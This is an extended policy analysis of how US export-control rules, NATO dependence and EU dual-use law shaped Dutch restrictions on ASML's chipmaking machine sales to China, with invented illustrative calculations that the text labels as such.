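Throughout the talks with the Dutch, instead of relying on persuasion, the US Commerce Department could write a rule requiring ASML to get Washington's permission before shipping machines from Veldhoven to China. In October 2023 it wrote one for two immersion models, and within a year the Dutch government had taken over the licensing of both. It is less clear how much the prospect of such a rule explains the earlier Dutch decisions.

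A US rule of this kind first brings a foreign-made product under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether the product then needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it. Dutch law does not oblige ASML to obey, but the Commerce Department can fine a foreign firm that ignores its rules or forbid American suppliers to deal with it, and ASML needs those suppliers.

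### American content and American tools

The Commerce Department uses two main tests to decide whether its rules cover a foreign-made machine. Press accounts often treat them as the same test, although a machine can meet one without meeting the other.

The de minimis rule counts American content by value:

controlled US share = value of controlled US content / value of the whole machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* (2015) put the usual threshold for controlled American content at 25% for goods going to most countries, including China, and at 10% for a small group of countries under tighter restrictions. An American part counts as "controlled" only if it would need US authorisation to be sent on its own to the machine's final destination. Many ordinary parts would not, so a machine can be well over a quarter American and still fall below the 25% threshold.

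The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) applies to foreign-made products depending on how they were made. A machine with no American parts can be covered if its maker used certain US technology or software, or if key equipment in the factory that made it derives from US technology. The rule has several versions, each limited to particular products, destinations or customers. In 2020 the Commerce Department used one to cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, stopped taking Huawei's orders. In October 2022 the department added versions for advanced computing chips and supercomputers, but none for chipmaking machines.

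An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. A €60 million lithography machine contains €18 million of American parts, of which €6 million worth would need a licence to go to China, so its controlled US share is 10%. If the maker replaced every American part, that share would fall to zero, but the machine would still contain ordinary chips from factories that use American tools.

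| Test (illustrative example) | Machine with 10% controlled US content | Same machine with no US parts |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis rule, 25% threshold | Outside US rules | Outside |
| De minimis rule, 0% threshold | Inside | Outside |
| FDPR in its December 2024 form, before exemptions | Inside | Inside |

A company slightly over a 25% threshold can avoid the US rules by replacing a few parts. With a 0% threshold, it has to replace every controlled part, and the broadest form of the FDPR still applies if it does.

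The 25% threshold was a concession to allies. Before March 1987, any American content brought a foreign product under US rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008), the Commerce Department introduced thresholds to ease a major trade dispute with allies, who strongly objected to US claims over goods with trivial American content. In 2023, the department returned to a 0% threshold for certain ASML machines.

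### What ASML gets from the United States

ASML's most important American supplier is Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns. Cymer makes the lasers that produce 193 nm light for immersion machines. It also developed the EUV light source, which fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that emits 13.5 nm light. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 to speed up that work. ASML also makes other major modules for its machines in Wilton, Connecticut. US national laboratories did much of the early EUV research in the 1990s, in a programme that ASML joined.

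These items fall under different tests. A laser made in San Diego counts as American content, whoever owns the factory. Know-how from an American laboratory does not count as content, but it could bring a machine under the FDPR if the maker used it directly.

American parts and technology make up a modest share of the value of ASML's machines. The optics come from Zeiss and the high-power laser in the EUV light source comes from Trumpf, both German companies, and final assembly takes place in Veldhoven. This is why the 25% test did not cover the EUV machine in 2018. Soon after the October 2022 controls, van der Lugt and van der Putten also put the EUV machines below the threshold in *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*. They pointed out that Washington would have to lower the threshold to block those machines, and that a lower threshold could also catch advanced DUV machines.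 Washington did roughly this a year later, but applied the new threshold only to DUV machines.

A lithography machine can depend heavily on American parts that make up only a small share of its value, because it is useless without a light source. This dependence gives US rules their force in practice. The 25% test did not capture it, because the test measured the American share of the machine's value and not how hard the American parts would be to replace.

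### The 0% threshold of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) used the content test for ASML's machines, and not the FDPR. From 17 November 2023 it removed the de minimis threshold for immersion machines that met all of these conditions:

- their overlay was above 1.50 nm and no more than 2.40 nm;
- they were going to be used to develop or produce advanced logic chips, roughly the 16 or 14 nm generation and below;
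- the country they were first exported from did not have them on its own control list.

The range began exactly where the Dutch order of that September stopped. The US list also included the more accurate machines, but the department kept the ordinary threshold for them. It had little reason to change it, because the Netherlands and Japan already required licences for those machines.

The last condition was an offer to allies. The department explained that it "does not need to impose additional controls" if another country had an equivalent control. Japan had put immersion machines on its list on 23 July 2023, according to a footnote. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that only Japan then qualified, so the rule applied to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines from the Netherlands.

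To qualify for the exemption, the exporting country had to list the machines, but the regulation did not require it to refuse any sales. The Dutch government could in principle have listed both models and then licensed every sale. But US officials would have noticed, and they could have rewritten the condition quickly, because export control rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. This also made the earlier threats more believable, since the department could carry them out without a vote in Congress or months of consultation.

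In the same rule, the department loosened its October 2022 restrictions on US citizens and residents so that they could more easily work for companies based in closely allied countries. This made employing Americans less risky for ASML at the same time as its use of American parts was becoming a greater risk.

### The exemption of December 2024

A year later the department did turn to the FDPR, after finding that Chinese companies were still buying foreign-made equipment that depended on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two new versions of the rule, effective on 2 December. One covers the most sensitive chipmaking equipment going to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The other covers a wider range of equipment going to named companies,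 mostly Chinese, that the department links to advanced chip production.

Both extend to machines that merely contain a product of American-derived tools. If a deposition machine built in Asia has a control chip made with an American etching tool, the whole machine can come under US rules. The department says American tools are so common in chip factories that it can presume any chip was made with at least one. It therefore treats even a single chip as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. All modern chipmaking machines need chips to work, so the presumption covers almost all of them.

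The department then exempted 33 countries from most of this, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany but not South Korea or Taiwan. For equipment covered because of where it was going, an unlisted country could still qualify if it had "equivalent" controls. That standard was stricter than in 2023, because the country now had to list the item and also judge licence applications by the same policy as the United States. The Netherlands did not have to meet it because it was exempt by name.

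The department justified the list by saying that these governments belong to international export control groups and have the legal authority to control the equipment. This cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea was left off the list and it also belongs to one of those groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Some listed countries also had not yet matched the US controls when they were exempted. The Netherlands, for example, added controls in 2025, after its exemption. US officials either knew the Dutch would add these controls or trusted them to do so, and in both cases the Dutch had an exemption they could lose.

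The exemption did not cover companies with Chinese parents, and it depended partly on where a shipment started. Washington had deferred to Dutch export licensing but had not exempted ASML as a company. ASML could still need a US licence to send an NXT:1980i to one of the named companies from a country that was not among Washington's closest partners, or to transfer one to such a company inside China.

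### Why an ally may prefer its own licences

If the Dutch government refuses a US request and Washington imposes its own rule, ASML loses the sales anyway and US officials decide which exceptions to make. If the Dutch adopt controls themselves, ASML still loses sales, but Dutch officials write the list, choose the starting date and decide each application. This choice depends on the US exemptions. Without them, ASML would need permission from both governments, and Washington could block sales that the Dutch had licensed.

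A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that Washington acts alone if the Dutch refuse, *S* the cost of the sales that ASML would then lose, and *D* the value to the Dutch of making licensing decisions themselves. Let *S′* be the cost of the sales lost under Dutch controls, and *C* the other costs of consenting, such as Chinese retaliation. Consent is the better choice when

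*p* × (*S* + *D*) > *S′* + *C*

With invented values of *S* = 100, *D* = 20, *S′* = 80 and *C* = 16, the Dutch should consent only if they think the chance of US action is above 96/120, or 80%. If they can negotiate a shorter list and keep the deal quiet, so that *S′* falls to 60 and *C* to 12, the threshold drops to 60%. The Dutch got both in 2023, when the list left out two immersion models and nobody announced the understanding. A threat can therefore work even if the ally isn't certain the US will act, provided that the demand is modest and the ally can comply without much publicity.

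The model leaves out Dutch concerns about the machines themselves. A government that thinks a sale is dangerous loses less by blocking it, so a weaker threat is enough to persuade that government. The MATCH Act, a US bill from April 2026, would raise *p* close to 1 by setting a legal deadline for allies.

The US rules that Washington threatened to impose were weaker than the Dutch controls it wanted. Dutch licences apply whether or not a machine contains American parts, and Dutch customs officers can stop a shipment at the border. Dutch controls also deal better with servicing. Domino Theory, a news site, pointed out in September 2024 that the FDPR does not explicitly cover work on a machine after its sale. US rules could stop an American engineer from repairing an immersion machine in an advanced Chinese factory, but a Dutch engineer could still go.

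### Did the threat move the Dutch government?

*US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion* (van Gerven, 2023) summarises the best-known account of the threat, which comes from Politico. In that account, US officials first tried to win over the Dutch through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for transatlantic economic policy, but failed because the EU has no say over its members' national security. They then appealed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Dutch would not sign an agreement that singled out China. Finally, with the FDPR "dangling over the talks", the Dutch could either draw up their own controls, perhaps with some room for manoeuvre, or let the United States block ASML's exports.

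Van Gerven concludes that the Dutch had little choice, but his explanation of the law is shaky. He says the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) used to depend on a product having 25% American components, but that threshold comes from the separate de minimis rule. He also suggests that a recent update might already have brought any product with American components under US control. The October 2022 versions of the FDPR covered chips and supercomputers, so in January 2023 Washington would still have had to write a new rule to stop ASML's immersion machines. It could have done so within weeks, which made the threat plausible. Van Gerven's account also relies on what officials said about private talks, and they had reasons to overstate or understate the pressure.

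The evidence is much better for September 2024, when the Dutch added the 1970i and 1980i to their list only after Washington had done so, using the same overlay range. Domino Theory interprets the measure as an attempt to regain some autonomy, and adds that filing applications in two countries had been a nuisance for ASML. On that reading, the US rule already restricted the sales, and the Dutch measure changed only which government restricted them.

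The EUV case is evidence against the threat's importance, because the Dutch let ASML's export licence lapse even though no US rule covered the sale. Washington could have threatened to lower the threshold for US content, but its known campaign relied on persuasion. The Dutch also gave up much less than in 2023.

The omission of the 1970i and 1980i in 2023 is ambiguous. It may mean that the threat left the Dutch some choice, since otherwise they might have copied the US position in full. Or it may mean that they were acting under threat and offered the minimum to see whether the US would accept it. The Dutch may also have thought they had room to bargain. Van der Lugt and van der Putten report that the government believed ASML's importance to the industry gave it a strong position in the talks.

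Several reports in the summer of 2024 said that US officials were threatening to use the FDPR to make the Dutch restrict servicing, though Domino Theory doubted that they legally could. Investors took the threats seriously: in July, news that Washington was considering further controls had cut ASML's market value by $43 billion in a day. The Dutch government still announced no general halt to servicing. It gave way completely on the two machine models that Washington could control by itself, but only partly on repairs, which Washington could not easily control.

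That pattern suggests the threat worked best where US officials could plainly carry it out. It doesn't prove this, because a halt to servicing would also have hurt ASML and its customers more than the loss of two older models. The threat did not end the dispute. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other countries were undermining US controls. He threatened unilateral action if allies including the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate. Kessler did not specify his demands, but van Gerven suggested they might concern servicing, which the Dutch reportedly still allowed.

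The threat probably played little part in the 2019 decision, some part in the January 2023 decision, and a decisive part in the September 2024 decision.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States had tried to impose a rule of this kind on European companies before, and had to withdraw it. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was using European equipment and loans to build a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and, in a step similar to today's FDPR, to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. One such licensee was the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique, which made turbine parts to General Electric's designs.

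European governments refused to accept the US ban. They had signed contracts, they wanted the gas, and unemployment was high. They also resented that American farmers could go on selling grain to the Soviet Union. The French government ordered companies to deliver, and the British government forbade several companies to comply with the ban. Washington responded by denying American goods and technology to firms that shipped equipment. The European Community protested that the measures had no proper basis in international law and also seemed to conflict with US law.

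One of the resulting lawsuits reached a court in The Hague. A French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, sensors that pick up vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor Nederland, was a Dutch company with an American parent and said the embargo prevented it from delivering, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*. The buyer asked the court to order delivery.

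In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), decided on 17 September, the court considered whether international law gave the United States any right to regulate the sale. It went through three possible grounds:

- Nationality. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, but Sensor was founded under Dutch law and had its seat in the Netherlands, so it was Dutch, whoever owned it.
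- Protection. A state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or other vital interests. The court did not accept that a foreign policy aim was enough.
- Effects. A state may act against foreign conduct that causes direct and unlawful harm on its territory. A sale of geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union did not.

The court found that none of them applied and ordered Sensor to deliver. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed on a plan for trade with the Soviet Union, but the French government promptly denied being part of it.

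The episode shows that a US threat can fail when allied governments are united and willing to order their companies to defy it, but it is a weaker guide to ASML's position. The ruling dealt with a company that the United States claimed authority over because its owner was American, while the rules of 2023 and 2024 base that authority on what is inside a machine or how its parts were made. A Dutch judge might reject that claim too, but could not make an American supplier ship a laser. Sensor already had the geophones to sell, whereas ASML needs a steady supply of American parts to build its next machine.

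The politics were different too. By 2020 the Dutch government had its own concerns about chip technology, and in October 2022 Washington restricted American companies first, which removed the grievance that the grain sales had caused. European objections have not permanently deterred Washington. Congress passed further sanctions in 2021 against two Russian gas pipelines, Nord Stream 2 and TurkStream (Voetelink 2022). But the EU has since gained the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows countermeasures against economic pressure.

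### Designing out American parts

Even when a threat succeeds, it gives foreign companies a reason to stop buying American products, which the industry calls "designing out". After the October 2022 controls, many companies warned the Commerce Department that designing out would hurt American suppliers and make the controls ineffective over time. The department replied that it had narrowed the rules and given allied companies time to adjust. It had already acknowledged, in its 2008 revision of the de minimis rule, that a heavier compliance burden gives companies more incentive to buy parts elsewhere.

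Van der Lugt and van der Putten write that Nikon advertised its lithography machines to Chinese customers as free of American technology, and that some Chinese companies switched to Japanese machines to avoid future uncertainty. Those companies were reacting to the possibility that Washington would lower the threshold for American content, which it did a year later.

ASML would find it hard to avoid the rules by removing American parts from its machines. The Japanese company Gigaphoton could supply lasers for immersion machines, but under a 0% threshold ASML would have to replace every controlled American part, and each replacement would have to work in a machine that aligns patterns to within a couple of nanometres. For EUV machines, Cymer is the only supplier of the light source. ASML could in theory move Cymer's work out of San Diego, but that would take years, and Washington could restrict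 the technology transfer.

The December 2024 version of the FDPR makes it even harder to design out American technology, because a company would have to avoid every chip made with American tools. This protects the threat in the short run, but in the long run it gives foreign companies and governments a reason to want chip factories without American equipment, which the Chinese government also wants. How long the threat lasts therefore depends on how often Washington uses it. A rule that covers two models and ends once the ally acts gives ASML little reason to redesign its machines, while repeated or open-ended rules would make the expense of a redesign easier to justify.

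The FDPR also risks losing the cooperation of governments. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, describes it as quick and comprehensive but damaging to relations with allies, and predicts that allies who bear the costs of US decisions without being consulted "will eventually stop cooperating with them". The Dutch were still cooperating in April 2025, when the latest additions to their export controls took effect. But those additions came with an exemption from the US rules, so they are little evidence of what the Dutch would do if Washington removed it.

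## Did NATO membership and US military protection buy Dutch agreement?

The Netherlands has relied on American protection since 1949, when it founded NATO with the United States and ten other countries. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and the United States has by far the strongest forces. Dutch ministers could hardly forget this when Washington asked them to restrict ASML's sales. But the claim that NATO explains their consent can mean three different things, and each would leave different evidence:

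- US officials made protection conditional on export controls. The evidence would be a document, leak or memoir in which an official tied troops, weapons, intelligence or Article 5 to ASML's sales.
- Dutch ministers feared that refusing would damage the alliance, although nobody threatened this. The evidence would be internal Dutch advice that cited the alliance as a reason to agree, and a government that became more willing to agree as it needed more protection.
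- The Dutch shared the American view that China's purchases were dangerous. The evidence would be Dutch assessments that did not depend on American information, and Dutch measures that Washington had not requested.

### Did US officials make protection conditional?

No known official statement or parliamentary answer confirms or denies that US officials linked military protection to export controls. One member of parliament, Zeedijk of New Social Contract, came close to asking in January 2024, after the government had withdrawn part of an ASML licence. Zeedijk asked whether the Americans had requested the withdrawal and whether they had promised anything in return. The trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, replied that the government was in regular contact with allies and would not comment on the content of those talks (Tweede Kamer (2024)). His reply reveals little, because the government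 gave similar answers to most questions about the talks. Memoirs or newly released documents could still show whether US officials made the link, though Rutte has had a further reason for discretion since he became NATO's secretary general in October 2024.

US officials did appeal to the alliance, both publicly and privately. In The Hague in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked allies not to do anything that would "endanger our shared security interest", Reuters reported, though he did not mention chip equipment. A senior US official privately told Dutch diplomats that year that "good allies do not sell this type of equipment to China", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The official also pointed out that ASML needed American components and that the US government could stop their export to the Netherlands.

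The campaign against the EUV sale therefore included at least one veiled threat as well as persuasion. But the official threatened to withhold parts, and no account of the talks mentions a threat to withhold military protection.

A threat to withhold protection would also have been hard to believe. The Netherlands borders Germany and Belgium, so the United States could not easily defend those countries and leave it out. Abandoning an ally over exports of chipmaking machines would have made other allies doubt Article 5. Washington can more plausibly offer or refuse smaller benefits, such as weapons sales and access to technology.

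The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2025) makes an offer of this kind. It says Washington could give better treatment on trade, technology sharing and defence procurement to countries that take more responsibility for security in their own regions and "align their export controls with ours". This is the clearest official link between export controls and military benefits, but the White House published it in December 2025, after the Dutch had adopted all their controls on ASML's machines. The offer also concerns what allies can buy and share, not whether the United States would defend them. According to de Hoop Scheffer's *The Trump Administration's National Security Strategy*, the strategy's condition for US support for NATO is that Europeans do more for their own defence.

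### The war in Ukraine and the cost of refusing

There is better evidence that dependence on the United States influenced the Dutch without an explicit threat. In October 2020 the defence ministry advised the foreign ministry not to let ASML export any EUV machines to China, advice that became public in January 2023 through a freedom of information request (Euronews 2023). The defence ministry argued that if China had the machines, a NATO country would be much more likely to face advanced weapons that China had produced independently. It also cited an "urgent appeal" from the United States, "our most important strategic security partner", not to export them.

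This document is the strongest evidence that the alliance mattered, because Dutch officials were writing to each other and not to Washington or the public. They treated the American request as a separate reason from the danger of the machines. The document doesn't show how much weight each reason carried, or whether the ministry would have given the same advice without the request. It also concerns only EUV machines, so it is weaker evidence about the costlier decision on immersion machines.

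By the time of that decision, Russia had invaded Ukraine. On 13 January 2023, four days before he met Biden, Rutte told reporters that the Netherlands was the most transatlantic country in the EU because it understood how vital American military power was. He also said the Dutch chip industry gave the country confidence in such talks, so he did not feel under pressure. Two days later Schreinemacher said she expected the talks to be friendly because the partnership with the United States was about more than one company. Both statements appear in *Small state influence in high stakes games* (van Veen, 2024), a master's thesis at Leiden University.

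At the White House, Rutte said the Netherlands was considering sending a Patriot air defence system to Ukraine, but reported only "gradual progress" on chips, according to CEPA. Ten days later, talks led by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, produced the understanding. Durbin and Madhani (2023) reported in *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* that a White House spokesman said the talks covered emerging technologies, aid to Ukraine and other issues.

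A shared agenda does not show that the two sides traded one item for the other. The Dutch were also offering help to Ukraine, so American aid was not simply a concession to them. But they needed the United States to keep arming Ukraine, which gave them a reason to avoid a quarrel over ASML.

In February, Rutte wrote in the newspaper NRC that the 21st century would be "the century of democracy and thus the century of America", and praised American support for Ukraine. OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips*, a Polish analysis from September 2023, cites the article as a sign that the Dutch government put relations with Washington ahead of those with Beijing. That may be right, but the article was about Ukraine and appeared more than three weeks after the January understanding. *'I cannot see how this will be China's century'* (Gordon 2023) does not report that Rutte linked American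 protection to chips.

Van Veen concludes that security dependence was one of the main reasons for Dutch consent, based partly on ministers' repeated statements that the alliance was important. Those statements are weak evidence, because Dutch ministers routinely praise the alliance, including when they oppose an American proposal. Van Veen acknowledges that many records of the negotiations remain closed.

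The model of the Dutch choice in the discussion of US rules can include this kind of dependence. Let *V* be the value of American protection to the Dutch, and *q* the amount by which refusing would lower their chance of receiving it. Consent is then the better choice when

*p* × (*S* + *D*) + *q* × *V* > *S′* + *C*

where *p* is still the chance that Washington imposes its own rule, *S* + *D* is what the Dutch would then lose, and *S′* + *C* is the cost of consenting. With the first set of invented values, the Dutch needed to think the chance of US action was above 80% before they consented. Suppose protection is worth 1,200 in the same units and refusing would lower the chance of receiving it by one percentage point. That adds 12 to the left side, and the threshold falls to 70%. If refusing lowered the chance by more than eight points, the Dutch would consent without any threat of US rules.

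US protection is so valuable that even a slight fear of losing it can affect the Dutch decision, so US officials may not have needed to mention it. But if the Dutch believe that refusing would not affect their protection, *q* is zero and their dependence gives Washington no leverage over ASML.

### What Dutch intelligence services reported about China

At first the Dutch government does not seem to have shared Washington's concern. James Lewis of CSIS said of the EUV machine in *The Chip Choke Point* (De Chant, 2021), "Left to their own devices, the Dutch would have approved the license", and added that the United States had to "lean on them largely on security grounds". In the same article, Noah Barkin of the research firm Rhodium Group said that European governments had been worrying about Chinese takeovers of their companies, not about exports, and that the American approach took the Dutch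 by surprise. The 2018 licence supports this account.

Within two years, the defence ministry had set out a detailed military case. According to van Veen's summary, the ministry thought that two EUV machines would help China make more advanced chips and build an independent chip industry. The chips could improve target recognition, missile navigation, encryption and autonomous weapons, and China could pass such weapons to other countries. Van Veen believes that the ministry relied partly on American security analysis, and Rutte had seen the US intelligence report the year before. A small country that depends on an ally for information may come to share that ally's concerns, but its agreement can still be sincere.

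The Dutch intelligence services also made their own assessments. The military service, MIVD, reported that China was seeking foreign expertise to develop its military technology, including Dutch knowledge of lithography. Van Leeuwen cited its 2021 and 2022 annual reports on this point in his answer to Zeedijk. The 2021 report covers the year before Washington asked for restrictions on immersion machines. In a later annual report, MIVD said that Chinese spies had targeted the Dutch semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries to strengthen China's armed forces, according to the South China Morning Post. OSW writes that both MIVD and the civilian service, AIVD, called China the "biggest threat" to the Netherlands' technological position.

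They had specific cases to worry about. According to OSW, ASML has reported several data leaks and espionage incidents since 2015. In one, ASML sued a company founded by a former employee in the US over stolen software. ASML won, but never received its compensation because the company was insolvent. In February 2023 ASML accused another former employee, in China, of taking confidential information, its second such accusation in less than a year. Schreinemacher called this "very worrying", Gordon reported.

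However, a government that fears espionage has good reason to protect ASML's designs, but it could still let the company sell finished machines. MIVD's warnings about military use are more relevant to sales, but they do not explain why the Dutch acted when they did, since the service was giving similar warnings in 2022, while ministers were resisting the American request.

The other measures the Dutch pursued are better evidence that they shared Washington's concern. OSW reports that in 2023 the government gained powers to block foreign takeovers in strategic sectors, reviewed university programmes with foreign funding and considered vetting students from outside the EU in technical subjects. Washington is not known to have asked for any of these measures, and they did not help American companies compete with Dutch ones. A government trying only to satisfy its protector would have had little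 reason to go so far.

### NATO membership stayed the same while Dutch policy changed

The Netherlands was a NATO member both when it resisted American requests and when it accepted them, so membership alone cannot explain why its policy changed.

Dutch policy did not change in step with the country's need for protection. If that need had been decisive, the Dutch should have become more cooperative soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but ministers resisted for most of that year. In December the economy minister, Micky Adriaansens, said the country had its own economic interests, and CEPA reports that she wanted something substantial from the United States in return for new restrictions. By January 2023, Washington had restricted its own companies, was negotiating with Japan as well and could plausibly threaten to use the FDPR. The 2022 resistance may have been partly a bargaining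 position, so the war could still have made eventual agreement more likely, but these later changes explain the timing better.

Japan was also part of the understanding, so an ally did not have to be in NATO to agree. But Japan depends on the United States for its defence under a separate treaty, and American protection in general may have made both governments more willing.

By 2026 the Dutch government openly opposed the MATCH Act. In a June answer (Tweede Kamer, 2026), it objected to the bill's reach into other countries but said it shared its partners' security concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. It was therefore willing to oppose the United States publicly on one part of export policy while keeping its own controls. This is more consistent with a government that believes in some restrictions than with one that adopted them only to preserve US protection.

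### Greenland and Dutch trust in the United States

On 17 January 2026 President Donald Trump said he would impose a 10% tariff on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, after several of them sent troops to Greenland. The tariff would start on 1 February, rise to 25% on 1 June and last until the United States had a deal to acquire the island (Fortune, 2026). The Netherlands had sent two people to help prepare a NATO exercise. The foreign minister, David van Weel, called the threat "blackmail" and said it was "not the way to work with your allies" (DutchNews, *Trump's Greenland tariffs are "blackmail", says Dutch minister*). He also called the dispute a "wake-up call" for the EU to regain economic and military power (DutchNews, *Van Weel*, 2026).

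Three months later, Müller, van der Laan and colleagues at Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, surveyed 4,269 people for *Clingendael Barometer* (2026). They found that 78% thought the Netherlands depended on the United States for its military defence, down from 88% in 2024. Only 19% called the United States an ally. The most common description was a "necessary partner", which was also the most common for China. 56% thought that current American conduct could lead to the break-up of NATO, and 57% wanted Europe to set up its own military partnership outside it.

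The survey does not show how much of this mistrust came from Greenland. It had no comparable poll from just before the tariff threat, and Dutch opinion of the United States had already fallen by 19 percentage points in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Müller and colleagues. Clingendael's *Quest for Strategic Autonomy* (2025) already described growing Dutch unease about American protection. The US-Israeli strikes on Iran, which the Dutch government considers illegal, may also have affected opinion by the time of the 2026 survey. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack* lists the renewed threats over Greenland among several likely causes of falling trust across Europe. The tariff threat angered Dutch ministers and probably added to an existing decline in trust.

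The government has since made it a goal, in its 2026 coalition agreement, to depend less on the United States, though the agreement still calls NATO the cornerstone of collective security. In May the new prime minister, Rob Jetten, said it had been "naïve" to think that Europe could shelter under American protection forever at little cost. He promised to write the NATO target of spending 3.5% of GDP on core defence into law, and said the aim was a more equal alliance, not distance from the United States, according to DutchNews' *Jetten* (2026).

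Falling trust could make the Dutch more or less willing to consent. If they think American help is doubtful whatever they do, they have less reason to give up sales for it. If they think Trump rewards allies who please him, they may try harder to do so. So far they have agreed to spend more on defence, which is what Washington has explicitly demanded in return for protection, but have opposed its latest demand on chip equipment.

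### Can a security guarantee be the price of consent?

The Dutch case gives little support to the idea that the US can obtain a specific export restriction in exchange for a security guarantee. The Netherlands already had the guarantee before Washington asked for anything, and there is no evidence that US officials offered to strengthen it or threatened to withdraw it. Dependence on US protection probably made ministers take American requests more seriously and made them less willing to refuse outright, but it did not determine when they agreed or which machines they restricted.

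A new security guarantee might work differently for a country without one, but the Dutch case cannot show this. With an existing ally, benefits that Washington can grant or withhold one at a time, such as weapons sales or shared technology, are better suited to a bargain. The ally would still have to trust the United States to keep its side, and tariff threats against allies make that harder.

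## Why was the decision made in The Hague and not in Brussels?

The EU sets trade policy, so a Dutch minister cannot set a tariff on Chinese steel or sign a trade agreement with Washington. But under the EU treaties, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China involves both, because it limits trade for the sake of security.

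In 1995, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with this overlap in a case about a German furnace meant for Libya. It ruled that an export restriction is trade policy even when its purpose is security, so a national government may impose one only where EU law allows it. It also accepted that "public security" includes threats from abroad.

Under EU law, the EU decides which goods need an export licence in every member state, but national governments decide each application and can require licences for further goods. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) explained this division soon after the January understanding, and added that the Dutch decision to act outside the EU framework had still "raised eyebrows".

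### How the dual-use regulation works

The rules are in the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Suppose ASML wanted to ship an NXT:2000i, one of its newer immersion machines, to a Chinese chip factory in October 2023.

ASML would first check the common list in Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation. Under Article 3, an exporter anywhere in the EU needs a licence for anything on that list. The list's entries came from international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it included EUV machines but not the NXT:2000i.

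Article 4 lets Dutch officials require a licence for an unlisted machine case by case, depending on what they know about the buyer. ASML would need a licence if officials told it that the machine might be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles that carry them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. If ASML itself knew of such a use, it would have to tell the officials, who would then decide whether to require a licence.

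Article 9 lets a government ban exports of goods that are not on the EU list, or require licences for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. If the government draws up a national list, any machine with the listed technical specifications needs a licence, whoever is buying it. The government must notify the Commission and the other member states and give precise reasons. The Commission must publish the list but cannot veto it. The NXT:2000i was on the Dutch list, so ASML needed a licence to export it.

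Other governments can then use that list under Article 10. If a German company sold a similar machine, German officials could require a licence by telling the company that the machine might be intended for a use that threatened public security. Sidley (2021), a law firm, called national controls "transmissible" for this reason. The word makes the process sound more automatic than it is, since officials in the second country still have to notify the exporter.

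Schreinemacher did not expect other countries to follow quickly. In her March 2023 letter, in the records of the Tweede Kamer, she pointed out that few countries have this kind of equipment and that no government had ever used Article 10. The Commission published the first compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023 (University of Liège, 2023). WTTL's *EU compiling national export controls lists* reports that this compilation contained Dutch controls on chipmaking machines and Spanish controls on quantum computing and other technologies. The July 2026 compilation still had lists from only three countries (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The third was Finland, whose list covers high-performance chips, including the GPUs used for AI.

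More governments use Article 9 than this suggests. Nineteen of the 27 member states report extra controls under it in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), though some, such as Bulgaria, describe only a legal power to adopt them. Germany's controls cover specific equipment, including machines for etching chips, but unlike the Dutch order, they exempt exports to a group of partner countries.

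### Why EU law made servicing harder to stop

The regulation treats repairs separately from exports, which may help explain why the Dutch never announced the general halt to servicing that US officials wanted in 2024. Under Article 8, "technical assistance" includes repair and maintenance, even when an EU resident does the work in China. But the provider needs a licence only if the goods are on the common list and it knows, or officials have told it, that they may serve one of the weapons-related or military uses in Article 4. The licence requirement also exempts the minimum work needed to maintain or repair a machine exported under licence.

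In 2024 the EU's common control list included no immersion machines. A government may extend the EU rule on technical assistance to cover unlisted goods, but according to the Official Journal of the European Union, the Dutch extension covers only assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them. To stop an ASML engineer already in China from repairing an immersion machine, Dutch officials would have had to connect the repair to such weapons or write a new rule.

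### Article 4 or Article 9?

Before the Dutch published their order, CSIS guessed that they would use Article 4. This would let ministers act without a vote in parliament, where the governing coalition had a thin majority. CSIS thought US officials stressed China's nuclear weapons and missile work partly to remind the Dutch that Article 4 was available.

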